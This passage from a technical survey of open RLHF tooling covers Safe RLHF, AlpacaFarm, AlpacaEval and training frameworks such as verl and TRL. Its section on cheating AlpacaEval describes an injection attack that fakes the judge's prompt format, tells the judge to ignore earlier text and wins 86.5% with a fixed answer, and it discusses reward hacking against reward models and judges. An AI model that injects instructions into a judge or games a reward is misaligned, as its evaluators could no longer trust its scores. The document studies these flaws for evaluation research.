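Safe RLHF can run on the hardware of a well-equipped university laboratory, but not on a student's single desktop computer. It can require six models in memory: the one in training, a frozen copy of it, the reward and cost models, and two more that predict future reward and cost. With 7 billion parameters each and two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 84 gigabytes, more than the largest Nvidia A100 can hold. Chittepu and colleagues used four A100s and models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Liang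 and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with Safe RLHF in 19 hours on eight H100s. That is 152 GPU-hours, about a thousandth of the GPU time used for Olmo 3.1's reinforcement learning stage.

Their own method took four hours on the same machines. They used DPO to train four versions of a model, one each to be more helpful, less helpful, more harmless and less harmless. They then subtracted the parameters of the less helpful version from those of the more helpful one to get a "preference vector", a list of changes that make a model more helpful. They made a harmlessness vector the same way. Users can add the two vectors to the starting model in any proportions, without further training.

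These papers could have used other code, since general RLHF code was easy to find by 2025, but the data in the Peking release would have been harder to replace. Anthropic had published preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022, but Ji and colleagues believed theirs was the first dataset to rank the same answers separately on both. A study of the trade-off between the two needs those separate rankings. The release probably made this line of work possible for some groups, although all three teams already had good hardware or experience with similar methods.

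### What an average limit permits

Dai and colleagues first wrote a constraint that required every answer to have a cost of 0 or less. They found this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

The car theft example shows how large the difference is. A refusal there has a cost of −3 and the harmful answer has a cost of 2. A model that gives the harmful answer 60% of the time and refuses otherwise has an average cost of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so it satisfies a limit of 0. It also earns more reward than any safer mixture of the two answers, so training would favour it. Safety-Gymnasium's robots could not offset harmful steps with safe ones, because a safe step had a cost of 0.

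A stricter limit helps. In the second and third rounds, Dai's team required an average cost of −3 or less. In the example, only a model that always refuses would meet that limit. But the right limit depends on how widely a particular cost model's scores vary, so the designer again has to tune a number by hand.

Chittepu and colleagues address a related problem, which is that a measured average may fall under the limit by luck. After training, they test the model on 4,000 held-out examples and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost:

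$$\text{measured average} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs, $n$ is the number of examples, and $t$ is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. In 30 trials with a small model, it never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would occur only about 4% of the time, so the experiment supports the claim.

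The guarantee still covers only the average cost. A model that gave the harmful answer about car theft 58% of the time would pass, because its average cost would be −0.1 and the upper bound about −0.05. Chittepu's team also trained the cost model on rankings alone, without the safe and unsafe labels, so a cost of 0 need not mark the border between safe and harmful answers. This makes it unclear what the guarantee protects against. The guarantee also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the test set contains, which people trying to misuse a model won't do.

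Pandit and colleagues criticize the moving multiplier because it satisfies the limit only on average over training. They replace it with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is above the limit, and prove that a large enough penalty keeps any excess as small as the designer wants. They acknowledge that this still limits only the average cost across answers, but argue that a limit on every answer would make training brittle because the worst answer would dominate it. With the costs in the car theft example, any fixed penalty above 0.8 leads to the same mixture, in which 60% of answers are harmful.

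Their more direct reply is to check individual answers when the model is in use. The model writes ten answers to each question, and a program picks the one with the highest reward after a heavy penalty for any cost above the limit. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the selected answers safe, and 73 both safe and helpful. The same procedure with Safe RLHF gave 49 safe answers, of which 44 were also helpful. The drawbacks are that the model has to write ten times as much text, and that the quality of the selection depends on how accurate the cost model is.

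The more serious problem is that Safe RLHF's guarantees all concern a predicted cost, so they depend on the accuracy of the cost model. Pandit and colleagues report that, on 1,000 of the Peking group's own test examples, the model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. They think it reacts to words such as "dangerous" even in a refusal. These figures imply an accuracy of 58%, whereas Dai's team reported 84% to 96% for its cost models. A gap that wide suggests the two teams ran the model differently, perhaps with a different cut-off or text format, though neither paper settles this.

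Pandit's team also offers a mathematical explanation, but it is inconsistent with the formula that Dai's team published. In that formula, each comparison includes a label term for each of its two answers, so ten comparisons come with 20 label terms, and the balance stays the same however many answers there are. Pandit's team argues that comparisons outweigh labels as the number of answers grows, because five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels.

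The cost model seems to matter more than the form of the penalty. When Pandit's team changed only the penalty, the share of safe answers on the team's own prompts rose from 64.0% to 70.3%. Changing only the cost model raised it to 75.3%, and changing both raised it to 93.6%.

### Whose definition of harm

In these data, safety means that one answer to one question contains nothing harmful. Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single exchanges as a limitation. The data don't cover users who spread a dangerous request over several innocent-looking messages, or harm that builds up over a long relationship with a chatbot.

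The definition leaves out honesty too, except where a mistake affects law, morality or personal safety. In the guidelines' example, someone asks what happened on January 6th, and an answer about an election in Ukraine counts as safe although it is wrong. Other choices reflect who wrote the guidelines and where. Strong opinions about the US president or the Chinese government count as unsafe, and the entry on violence and incitement includes both arson and encouraging users to join demonstrations. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. A group that downloads the labels also gets these judgments, perhaps without ever reading the guidelines.

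The definition has spread further through reuse. Liang and colleagues used Beaver's cost model as one of their judges, and it rated the Safe RLHF version of Llama 3.1 8B as clearly more harmless than their own. Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, ranked the two in the opposite order. A paper that relied on the Beaver score alone would mostly measure agreement with the Peking group's annotators.

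Researchers could still depart from the original definition. Pandit's team wrote new labels that treat any potentially harmful information as unsafe, whatever the user's intention. Liang's team added preference vectors for honesty and for psychological support. In each case the researchers had to write or find other data, while the original definition came with the code. Most of the follow-up work is therefore about better ways to balance two given scores, and much less of it is about whether they are the right scores. Anthropic was already collecting data on helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022, so the Peking group didn't invent this framing.

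Companies such as Sony AI and Appier have taken part in the research, but none of these papers describes a commercial product trained with Safe RLHF. The BeaverTails licence forbids commercial use, so a company would have to collect its own labels. A company could still adopt the idea of scoring helpfulness and safety separately, but outsiders would struggle to tell. Chittepu and colleagues point out that DeepMind's Sparrow, in 2022, and Meta's Llama 2, in July 2023, also used separate models for the two scores. Both came before the Safe RLHF paper of October 2023, so a company that uses two scores today may have got the idea elsewhere.

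## AlpacaFarm: replacing paid annotators with a language model

The Peking University group built its Beaver models on Alpaca-7B, which Stanford University researchers had announced in March 2023. The Stanford researchers then asked whether a language model could replace the people who compare answers for RLHF. Their free toolkit, AlpacaFarm, used language models to simulate these comparisons, which made them about 50 times cheaper than human ones. It also made academic results depend on OpenAI models, several of which the company has since shut down.

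### A chat model for under $600

In early 2023, academics had no easily available model close in ability to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which made chat assistants hard to study. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues described a cheap workaround in *Alpaca*. Starting from 175 example tasks written by people, they prompted text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 similar tasks with answers, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on these examples, which took 24 GPU-hours and cost less than $100.

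Five of Alpaca's own developers compared it with text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small and covered everyday requests such as writing e-mails. The team also noticed that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003.

The price excludes what Meta and OpenAI had spent on their own models. The team prohibited commercial use of Alpaca because Meta's licence for LLaMA was non-commercial, OpenAI banned the use of its outputs to develop competing models, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. The team released its data and code immediately but consulted Meta before releasing any weights.

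The Alpaca team also put a public demo online and withdrew it about a week later, as Gizmodo reported in *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to 'Hallucinations' and Rising Costs*. The team mentioned hosting costs and inadequate content filters in its own notice. It used requests from the demo's real users to design its next project.

### Simulated annotators, an automatic test and working code

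*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) was meant to let researchers develop training methods on simulated feedback and then repeat only the promising experiments with human annotators. Anthropic had already trained models on AI feedback in 2022, but its aim was to make them less harmful. The Stanford team wanted to imitate human feedback realistically, including its inconsistency.

The toolkit simulates 13 annotators. Each combines an OpenAI model with a prompt to choose the better of two answers. Five use GPT-4, four ChatGPT and four text-davinci-003. The prompts differ in format and examples, and one includes an instruction to prefer long answers and another an instruction to prefer short ones.

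For training data, the program also reverses 25% of the judgments at random. It does this by replacing half of them with coin tosses, half of which match the model's judgment anyway. Because coin tosses are free, 1,000 training comparisons cost $6, while 1,000 evaluation comparisons, which have no added noise, cost $12. Crowdworkers cost $300 per 1,000 comparisons.

The automatic test contains 805 instructions from five public collections. The model under test and text-davinci-003 both answer each instruction, and the simulated annotators pick the better answer. The model's score is its win rate, the percentage of comparisons it wins. Privacy rules prevented the team from publishing the demo's requests, so it chose a mix of public instructions that resembled them. Win rates on this mix closely tracked win rates on 200 of the private requests. However, the team had left toxic and unsafe requests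 out of the 200, so the test measures helpfulness, not harmlessness.

The toolkit also includes code for PPO, DPO and several other methods. One is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. PPO did best with human feedback, raising the win rate from 44% to 55%, and reached its peak in under two hours on eight A100 processors. Anyone proposing a new method could compare it with this version of PPO without first working out the small details that Huang's team later catalogued.

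### How well the simulation matched people

The simulated annotators agreed with the majority view of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). Guessing would give 50% agreement, so neither the simulated annotators nor a single crowdworker reliably predicted which answer most people would prefer.

AlpacaFarm may have slightly raised GPT-4's measured agreement with people by removing one crowdworker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That person may well have been clicking at random, but a test of whether GPT-4 agrees with people shouldn't use agreement with GPT-4 to screen the annotators.

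The more important test was whether simulated feedback ranked training methods in the same order as human feedback. The paper gives a rank correlation of 0.98 in one place and 0.94 in another, where 1 means identical rankings. Recalculating both from the published win rates shows what they cover:

| Correlation | Models | What differs between simulation and reality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Ten, including GPT-4, ChatGPT, text-davinci-001 and the original LLaMA 7B | For those four, only the judging |
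| 0.94 | The six that the Stanford team trained | The judging, and the training feedback where a method used any |

The four outside models make the higher figure easier to reach, because any sensible judge would rank GPT-4 first and an untuned LLaMA last. The lower figure is closer to what users of the toolkit need to know, but two of its six models learned only from example answers, not preference data. The evidence that simulated training predicts real training therefore comes from the other four methods. They finished in the same order both times, which would happen by chance once in 24 tries. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and every model started from LLaMA 7B.

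PPO settings transferred less well from simulated to human feedback than the rankings of methods did. The best coefficient for PPO's penalty on drifting from the starting model was 0.002 with simulated feedback and 0.02 with human feedback, so a group that switched to human data would have to tune PPO again.

The savings matter most for repeated testing. The team paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons, which many laboratories could afford once. Evaluating a single model cost $242 with human annotators and about $10 with simulated ones. At those rates, a student who tests 50 versions of a model would spend about $12,000 on human evaluation or $500 on simulated evaluation.

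### Why the labels needed noise

When the Stanford team trained models on human feedback, win rates first rose with the reward model's scores, then fell while the scores kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimization, a form of reward hacking.

With a single GPT-4 prompt as the annotator, measured performance did not fall as optimization continued. A researcher who relied on that prompt would have concluded that more optimization is always better. The prompt also made best-of-1,024 sampling look much better than PPO, whereas people preferred PPO.

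AlpacaFarm attributes this to GPT-4 being too consistent. A single judgment from the GPT-4 prompt differed from the majority of its other judgments about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. Consistent labels are easy to learn, so the reward model makes fewer mistakes that training can exploit.

Random flips make the labels harder to learn without changing which answer wins more often. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time. After 25% of the labels are flipped at random, A wins 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of the time. Each comparison now carries less information, so a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons makes more mistakes.

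Further experiments supported this account. Adding flips to the single GPT-4 prompt produced the fall in win rates, but using 13 annotators without flips did not. The team tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced the effect. Since the researchers adjusted the noise until the effect appeared, the simulator is weak evidence about why over-optimization happens with people. Human disagreement also has patterns that random flips lack. Some readers, for example, consistently want more detail than others.

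The noise made AlpacaFarm more realistic but worse for training a finished model. People preferred the PPO model trained on noisy labels over text-davinci-003 only 43% of the time, about the same as before PPO. The figure was 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% with human feedback.

### AlpacaEval and the advantage of long answers

The Stanford team turned the automatic test into a separate tool, AlpacaEval, with a public leaderboard. According to its PyPI page, a test costs less than $10 and takes less than three minutes. By March 2024 the leaderboard had more than 120 models, and companies such as Snorkel AI and Contextual AI had models in the top 15. These entries are better evidence of use than stars or downloads, because somebody had to run each model on all 805 instructions. But researchers elsewhere published a similar test, MT-Bench, in the same year as AlpacaEval,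 so the use of language models as judges would probably have spread without Stanford's work.

AlpacaEval's best-known flaw, a bias toward longer answers, was already visible in AlpacaFarm. Crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. The developers at first did not correct this bias because people shared it. It became a problem with a public leaderboard, because anyone could raise a model's score by making it write more.

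*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the length of answers affects scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, which by then used a version of GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the opponent. Against its own standard answers, that model scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction uses a statistical model of the judge's choices:

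$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q + \ell + d)}}$$

$q$ stands for the quality of the tested model relative to its opponent, $\ell$ for the effect of the difference in length, and $d$ for how the instruction favours one model or the other. After fitting the formula to the judge's past choices, the program sets $\ell$ to 0 and recalculates the win rate. If the three terms add up to 0.4, the model wins 60% of the time. If $\ell$ was 0.6, removing it leaves −0.2, and the corrected win rate is 45%.

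With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement, measured on 38 models, is not quite statistically significant at the 5% level. In the new rankings, one GPT-4 version with short answers rose 20 places, while open models from Snorkel and Contextual fell eight. Dubois and his co-authors thought this fitted the hypothesis that developers of open models had exploited the length bias.

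The correction can also go wrong. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that it needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. If a model always writes long answers, the data contain little information about how its short answers would do.

### A fixed text that beat every real model

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program that returns the same text for every question could top the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. This "null model" reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, while the best verified score for a real model was 57.5%.

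Texts that simply claimed to be accurate and complete won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful text imitated the form that AlpacaEval sends to the judge. It closed the space for the answer early, included an instruction to ignore what came before, and added a fake task, "Output nothing", with two empty answers. The judge then compared the empty answers and tended to choose the first, which the text had labelled as its own. This trick alone won 76.8% of comparisons, and adding a prefix of gibberish found by random search raised the figure to 86.5%. The length correction made the problem worse by raising the final text's score from 76.9% to 86.5%.

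Anyone who read the answers would notice this attack at once, which is a good reason to publish them along with the score, but not to reject honest papers that use AlpacaEval. Subtler versions are more worrying, because training a model to score well with a judge could teach it to exploit similar weaknesses without anyone intending to cheat.

### When the company retires the judge

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024. This removed the source of Alpaca's training data and four of AlpacaFarm's 13 annotators. On 26 March 2026, OpenAI also shut down the GPT-4 Turbo version that served as AlpacaEval 2.0's judge. It recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as a replacement but now plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a laboratory that switched to either would have to replace its judge again within ten months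 of the GPT-4 Turbo shutdown.

Researchers can still reanalyse saved answers and judgments, so the old leaderboard remains usable as a record. But they can't add a new model scored by the same judge. They have to choose another judge, then either run every model again or accept that the new score isn't comparable with the old ones.

Updating a model judge can change which work it ranks highest, and the new ranking is not necessarily more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced three open-weight judges of machine learning research proposals with the next version from the same developer. Some automated research systems now use model judges for this task. The membership of the top 30% changed by 37% with Qwen, 39% with Gemma and 59% with Mistral. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for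 each. Adjusting the new scores to the old scale corrected the average but could not restore the old order.

AlpacaEval compares pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time, so the size of these shifts may not carry over, but other studies have found similar problems. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges are less biased towards long answers and towards answers in one position, but still have some bias. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording the judge's instructions changes its choices more than random variation does, a problem familiar from shared tests such as HELM.

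A laboratory can keep an open-weight judge's files indefinitely, so it can go on using the judge even if the developer retires it. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) introduce a library that runs AlpacaEval and three similar tests with any judge the user chooses. Their best open judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, matched human votes as well as the best proprietary judge they tried and cost about half as much. Its scores still can't be compared with those on the original leaderboard.

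All of the judges agreed poorly with people. The best reached 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers reached only 0.2 when they relabelled a separate sample by hand. They had tested the judges on 20 strong models whose answers are hard to tell apart, a situation that is increasingly normal. AlpacaFarm's 65% agreement came from much weaker models in 2023, so it doesn't show how well a judge works today.

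### Do judges pass on their own preferences?

The Stanford researchers found early on that simulated annotators preferred answers from the model behind the simulation. Their group, Tatsu Lab, also cautions on its public *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* that a judge may favour models trained on the judge's own outputs. In 2024, Dubois and his co-authors had three models judge the same five models. Mistral Large's win rate was 45.5% when it was the judge, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was, and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was. All three judges still ranked the five models in the same order.

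In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues tested whether the bias extends to models trained on the judge's output. This matters for work that follows Alpaca's method, in which a company's model writes the training data and may later judge the result. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, trained small "student" models on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the students.

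The bias score is the percentage by which a judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of two judges' ratings of that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rating is 20% above it. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias averaged 24% for students based on Mistral 7B and 28% for students based on Qwen 2.5 14B. If the two students were equally good, a bias of 28% would mean that each judge gave its own student 64% and the other 36%, so the winner would depend on which judge was used.

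For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the bias was close to zero. The score only detects differences between judges, so this could mean either that both judges rated each other's students fairly or that both overrated the same style.

A high score may also mean only that the judge couldn't detect errors in its own answers to hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answers with how often it favours wrong answers from an equally capable model, and counting only the difference as self-preference. Answer quality doesn't seem to fully explain these preferences, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that adjusted for quality and still found that judges favoured models from their own family.

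The risk to academic results depends on what a paper compares. AlpacaFarm gave every method the same training data, so any bias the judge has toward that data's style should help all methods about equally. The same applies to much of the Safe RLHF work, which used GPT-4 to compare models that all started from Alpaca-7B. But if a paper uses GPT-4o to compare a model trained on GPT-4o's answers with one trained on human answers, the judge's bias could favor the first model.

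## verl, OpenRLHF, Open Instruct and TRL: general frameworks for training with feedback

AlpacaFarm's PPO code ran in less than two hours on eight processors because the model had 7 billion parameters and wrote short answers. Larger models and longer answers require software that keeps dozens or hundreds of processors busy at once, and several free frameworks do this. None is specific to safety, since the same code can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write faster programs.

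### Four models taking turns

RLHF with PPO usually involves four language models, according to *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced verl. They are the reward model, the actor (the model being trained), the reference model (a frozen copy of the actor's starting version) and the critic. The critic predicts the reward partway through an answer, which helps PPO estimate how much each word contributed to the reward. Each training step has three stages: the actor writes answers to a batch of prompts, the other three models process those answers, and then the actor and the critic learn from the results.

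These models need a lot of memory. In the setup Sheng's team used, each parameter in training takes about 14 bytes: two for the parameter itself, four for the gradient (the direction in which to change it) and eight for the optimizer's running averages. With 7 billion parameters per model, the actor and critic therefore take 98 gigabytes each, while the reference and reward models, which aren't trained, take only 14 each. The total of 224 gigabytes fills nearly three 80-gigabyte processors before any work begins. At 70 billion parameters per model, the same calculation gives 28 processors. Software can reduce this by moving some of the data to the computer's ordinary memory, but that slows training.

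Generation is the slowest stage. A model can learn from a whole text at once, but it has to write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it reads all its parameters from memory for each one. In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that generation took about 80% of training time for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. It still took 56% in their later timing tests, which used vLLM, a specialized generation library.

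Models that reason at length before answering have made the imbalance worse. *Olmo 3* (2025) trained its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 28 machines with eight processors each. Twenty of the machines only generated text, and the other eight still spent 75% of their time waiting for it. Answers averaged 14,628 tokens, but some reached the limit of about 32,000. If every processor had waited for the longest answer in its batch, up to 54% of the computing power would have been wasted. Its software avoided this by starting a new answer as soon as one finished.

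### How OpenRLHF and verl divide the work

OpenRLHF places the four models on different processors. The scheduling library Ray coordinates them, vLLM generates the answers, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed handles the training. After each update, OpenRLHF copies the actor's new parameters to the processors that generate text. Hu's team compared OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed-Chat, an earlier framework that put all the models on the same processors. The team had tuned DeepSpeed-Chat and fixed some of its bugs, which made the comparison fairer than many. With 7-billion-parameter models, training on 1,024 prompts took 471 seconds in OpenRLHF and 855 in DeepSpeed-Chat. With 70-billion-parameter models, it took 4,489 seconds and 10,407 seconds, respectively. Across four model sizes, OpenRLHF was 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast.

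This design keeps two copies of the actor, and some processors sit idle until their model is needed. verl can train the actor and generate text with it on the same processors. It rearranges the actor's parameters between stages because training works best with the model split into many pieces, while generation works best with fewer pieces and more copies. In a test on 16 processors, splitting a 7-billion-parameter model two ways instead of eight cut generation time by 60%.

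The other main idea in verl is to separate the algorithm from the distributed system that runs it. A central program controls the order in which the models run, while separate programs handle the calculations inside each model. PPO then takes eight lines of code, and Safe RLHF takes five more. A student with a new idea about cost models could in principle edit a short script without changing the distributed system.

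Sheng and colleagues tested verl on up to 128 Nvidia A100 processors and found it 1.53 to 20.57 times as fast as competing frameworks. The largest speedup was over Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner, whose generation software lacked a standard way to reuse earlier calculations. For PPO, verl averaged 3.25 times the speed of OpenRLHF. The tests fixed every answer at 1,024 tokens, which removed the uneven lengths that slow down real training.

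Such comparisons quickly go out of date. Sheng's team tested an early version of OpenRLHF, and Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenRLHF was 1.22 to 1.68 times as fast as other leading frameworks. Each team found its own software to be the fastest, and both may have been right at the time.

Performance on a small cluster matters more to a university than performance on a large one. On eight processors, verl was at least 2.09 times as fast as the alternatives. With 16 to 64 processors, it ran fastest when all four models shared the same hardware, and separating them was faster only on larger clusters. Hu's team reported that OpenRLHF could train a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on four RTX 4090 gaming cards.

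Newer frameworks can run generation and learning at the same time on separate processors. The main drawback, according to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 such libraries, is that the actor has often changed between generating an answer and learning from it. Some libraries discard answers that are too old, and others correct for their age. This design also needs more processors than alternating between generation and learning, so it helps large clusters most.

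### What a training run costs

Hugging Face's survey gives generation speeds that can be used to estimate how long a run takes. Its example uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a critic. The model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the average for its group. With 64 prompts and eight answers each, one step needs 512 rollouts.

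If each rollout has 8,000 tokens, a step produces about 4.1 million. A 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 writes about 6,000 tokens per second across all the answers, so the step takes about 11 minutes. For a run of 500 steps, generation alone costs:

| Model size | Tokens per rollout | One step on one H100 | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 8,000 | 11 minutes | 92 GPU-hours |
| 32 billion | 32,000 | 3.7 hours | 1,850 GPU-hours |

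An eight-processor machine could finish the first job in about half a day and the second in nearly ten days, assuming that eight processors are eight times as fast as one.

Real runs take more GPU time, because the model also has to learn. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), runs with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters took 240 to 288 GPU-hours each, on the slightly newer H200. Failed and exploratory runs add far more. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) reports 320 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for a 7-billion-parameter model and 160 for a smaller one. Pilot and control runs took about 2,500 more, roughly five times the total for the two main runs.

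At $4 per GPU-hour, roughly the rate implied by Alpaca's training bill in 2023, generation would cost about $370 for the small job in the table and $7,400 for the large one. The pilot and control runs would cost a total of $10,000. Many university labs could pay for the small job, but fewer could afford to repeat the large one with several random seeds.

Researchers with less hardware often train for fewer steps. *Kevin* (2025), which built on OpenRLHF, stopped its runs at 40 to 50 steps because a full run took several days. Short runs can miss problems that appear later. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis in LLM RL* (2026) reports that small inconsistencies in numerical precision or settings can make training stall or collapse, often only after it has used a lot of computing power.

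### Open Instruct and the Tülu recipes

A framework leaves its users to find their own data and settings, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes these along with its training code, Open Instruct. Its Tülu models are worked examples of how to use the code. When Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released *Tülu 3*, they noted that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena came with its post-training data. They published their own data, along with the code, the test suite, a tool for removing test questions from training data, and an account of methods that had failed. Shengyi Huang, who led the reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, was a core contributor to Tülu 3.

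The recipe starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 and applies supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The finished 70-billion-parameter model averaged 76.2 on the institute's tests, compared with 74.1 for Meta's chat version of the same base model. An open recipe could therefore compete with a company's post-training in 2024, though it still depended on Meta's pretraining.

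The team also released the model as it stood after each stage. Other researchers can use these versions to study the effect of one stage without paying for those before it. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, shows why this is useful:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
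| Safety (average of six tests) | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

After DPO, the model scored much higher with AlpacaEval's judge but slightly lower on mathematics and safety. The safety changes are small and may be noise. Anyone with enough hardware to run the models can check, which isn't possible when a company makes only its finished model available.

The published data may be worth more than the code, because ordinary university laboratories can use it but could not generate it themselves. The institute generated synthetic training data for the later Olmo 3 models on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, which took about 4.9 million GPU-hours according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). That is more than 30 times the GPU time for Olmo 3.1's reinforcement learning stage, though the ratio is rough because the processors were of different types.

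### TRL, Tinker and the download figures

Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, maintains TRL, the most downloaded of these frameworks. TRL includes more than 75 post-training methods and can run on a single processor. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) rates the setup effort as low for TRL, high for OpenRLHF and very high for verl. The company is rating its own competitors, but the ratings fit the frameworks' designs, since OpenRLHF and verl are both meant to be used with Ray.

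This simplicity makes TRL slower. In March 2026 its GRPO code still generated all the answers in a batch before it began learning. The OpenRLHF team timed one pass through a set of school mathematics problems at 1,657 seconds with its own framework and 5,189 with TRL. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites this result but also shows that such figures can easily mislead. TRL's step timer covers only the learning stage, while verl's covers everything, so the times the two programs log for the same work can differ by a factor of up to five.

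Hugging Face also compiled figures on adoption in March 2026. They include two other free libraries, LLaMA-Factory and torchtune:

| Library | Downloads per month | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 |
| verl | 101,600 | 20,200 |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 |

TRL's owner chose what to count, and downloads make TRL look more popular than stars do. It has about 30 times as many downloads as verl but fewer stars. This is partly because installing Unsloth or Axolotl, two popular tools built on TRL, usually installs TRL too. Downloads also miss any group that copies verl or OpenRLHF from GitHub to change the code. LLaMA-Factory has by far the most stars but relatively few downloads, while torchtune had many downloads although its last release was 11 months old. The figures suggest that TRL is installed on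 many more computers than the others, but they can't show how many people use each library for research.

In October 2025, the start-up Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a paid service that provides hardware as well as software. A researcher writes an ordinary Python program that calls a few basic operations, such as generating text or calculating an update, and the company runs them on its own processors. Users can switch from a small model to one with 235 billion parameters by changing one line of code. Tinker uses a technique called LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged, so that many customers can share the same hardware.

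This lets a student with a laptop and some credit run experiments that would need a cluster if they had only free code. Thinking Machines gives university classes $250 in credit per student and offers research grants from $5,000, according to the company's *Tinker*. Duke University's *New Grant Funds Hands-On Experience with Large Language Models at Duke* describes a course that uses the credits. Users can train only the models the company offers, at the prices it sets. They also depend on the service staying open, much as AlpacaFarm's users depended on judges that were later retired, though Tinker's models have open weights and would still be available elsewhere.

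### Who maintains the infrastructure

Only two of the 16 libraries in Hugging Face's survey come from universities: SkyRL, from the University of California, Berkeley, and SLIME, from a group at Tsinghua University. A non-profit owns Open Instruct, and companies including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Alibaba and ServiceNow own the other 13. The survey covered only libraries designed to generate and learn at the same time, which matters most on large clusters, so companies' share of all post-training software is probably smaller.

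The survey lists verl under ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, although the project began partly at a university. The verl paper's first and last authors were at the University of Hong Kong and the other seven were at ByteDance. Both the company and Hong Kong's public research fund paid for the work. OpenRLHF's developers describe it as a community project, but its 2024 paper lists authors from ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and NetEase, and none from a university. Xibin Wu, a ByteDance engineer, co-wrote the verl paper and the OpenRLHF papers.

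This pattern makes sense because the frameworks need constant repair as new models, processors and generation libraries appear, and they need testing on clusters that few universities own. Companies have the hardware and can pay engineers whose careers don't depend on papers. OmniSafe, in contrast, runs on a desktop computer, and a few students could maintain it.

Universities benefit from this work without paying for it, but they have less influence over what gets built. Much recent effort has gone into very long answers and models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which few academics train. Company ownership doesn't guarantee that the code will be maintained, as torchtune's missing releases show. Because the code is open, another group can take it over, though a group taking over a system as complex as verl would need several experienced engineers.

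### The same algorithm with different defaults

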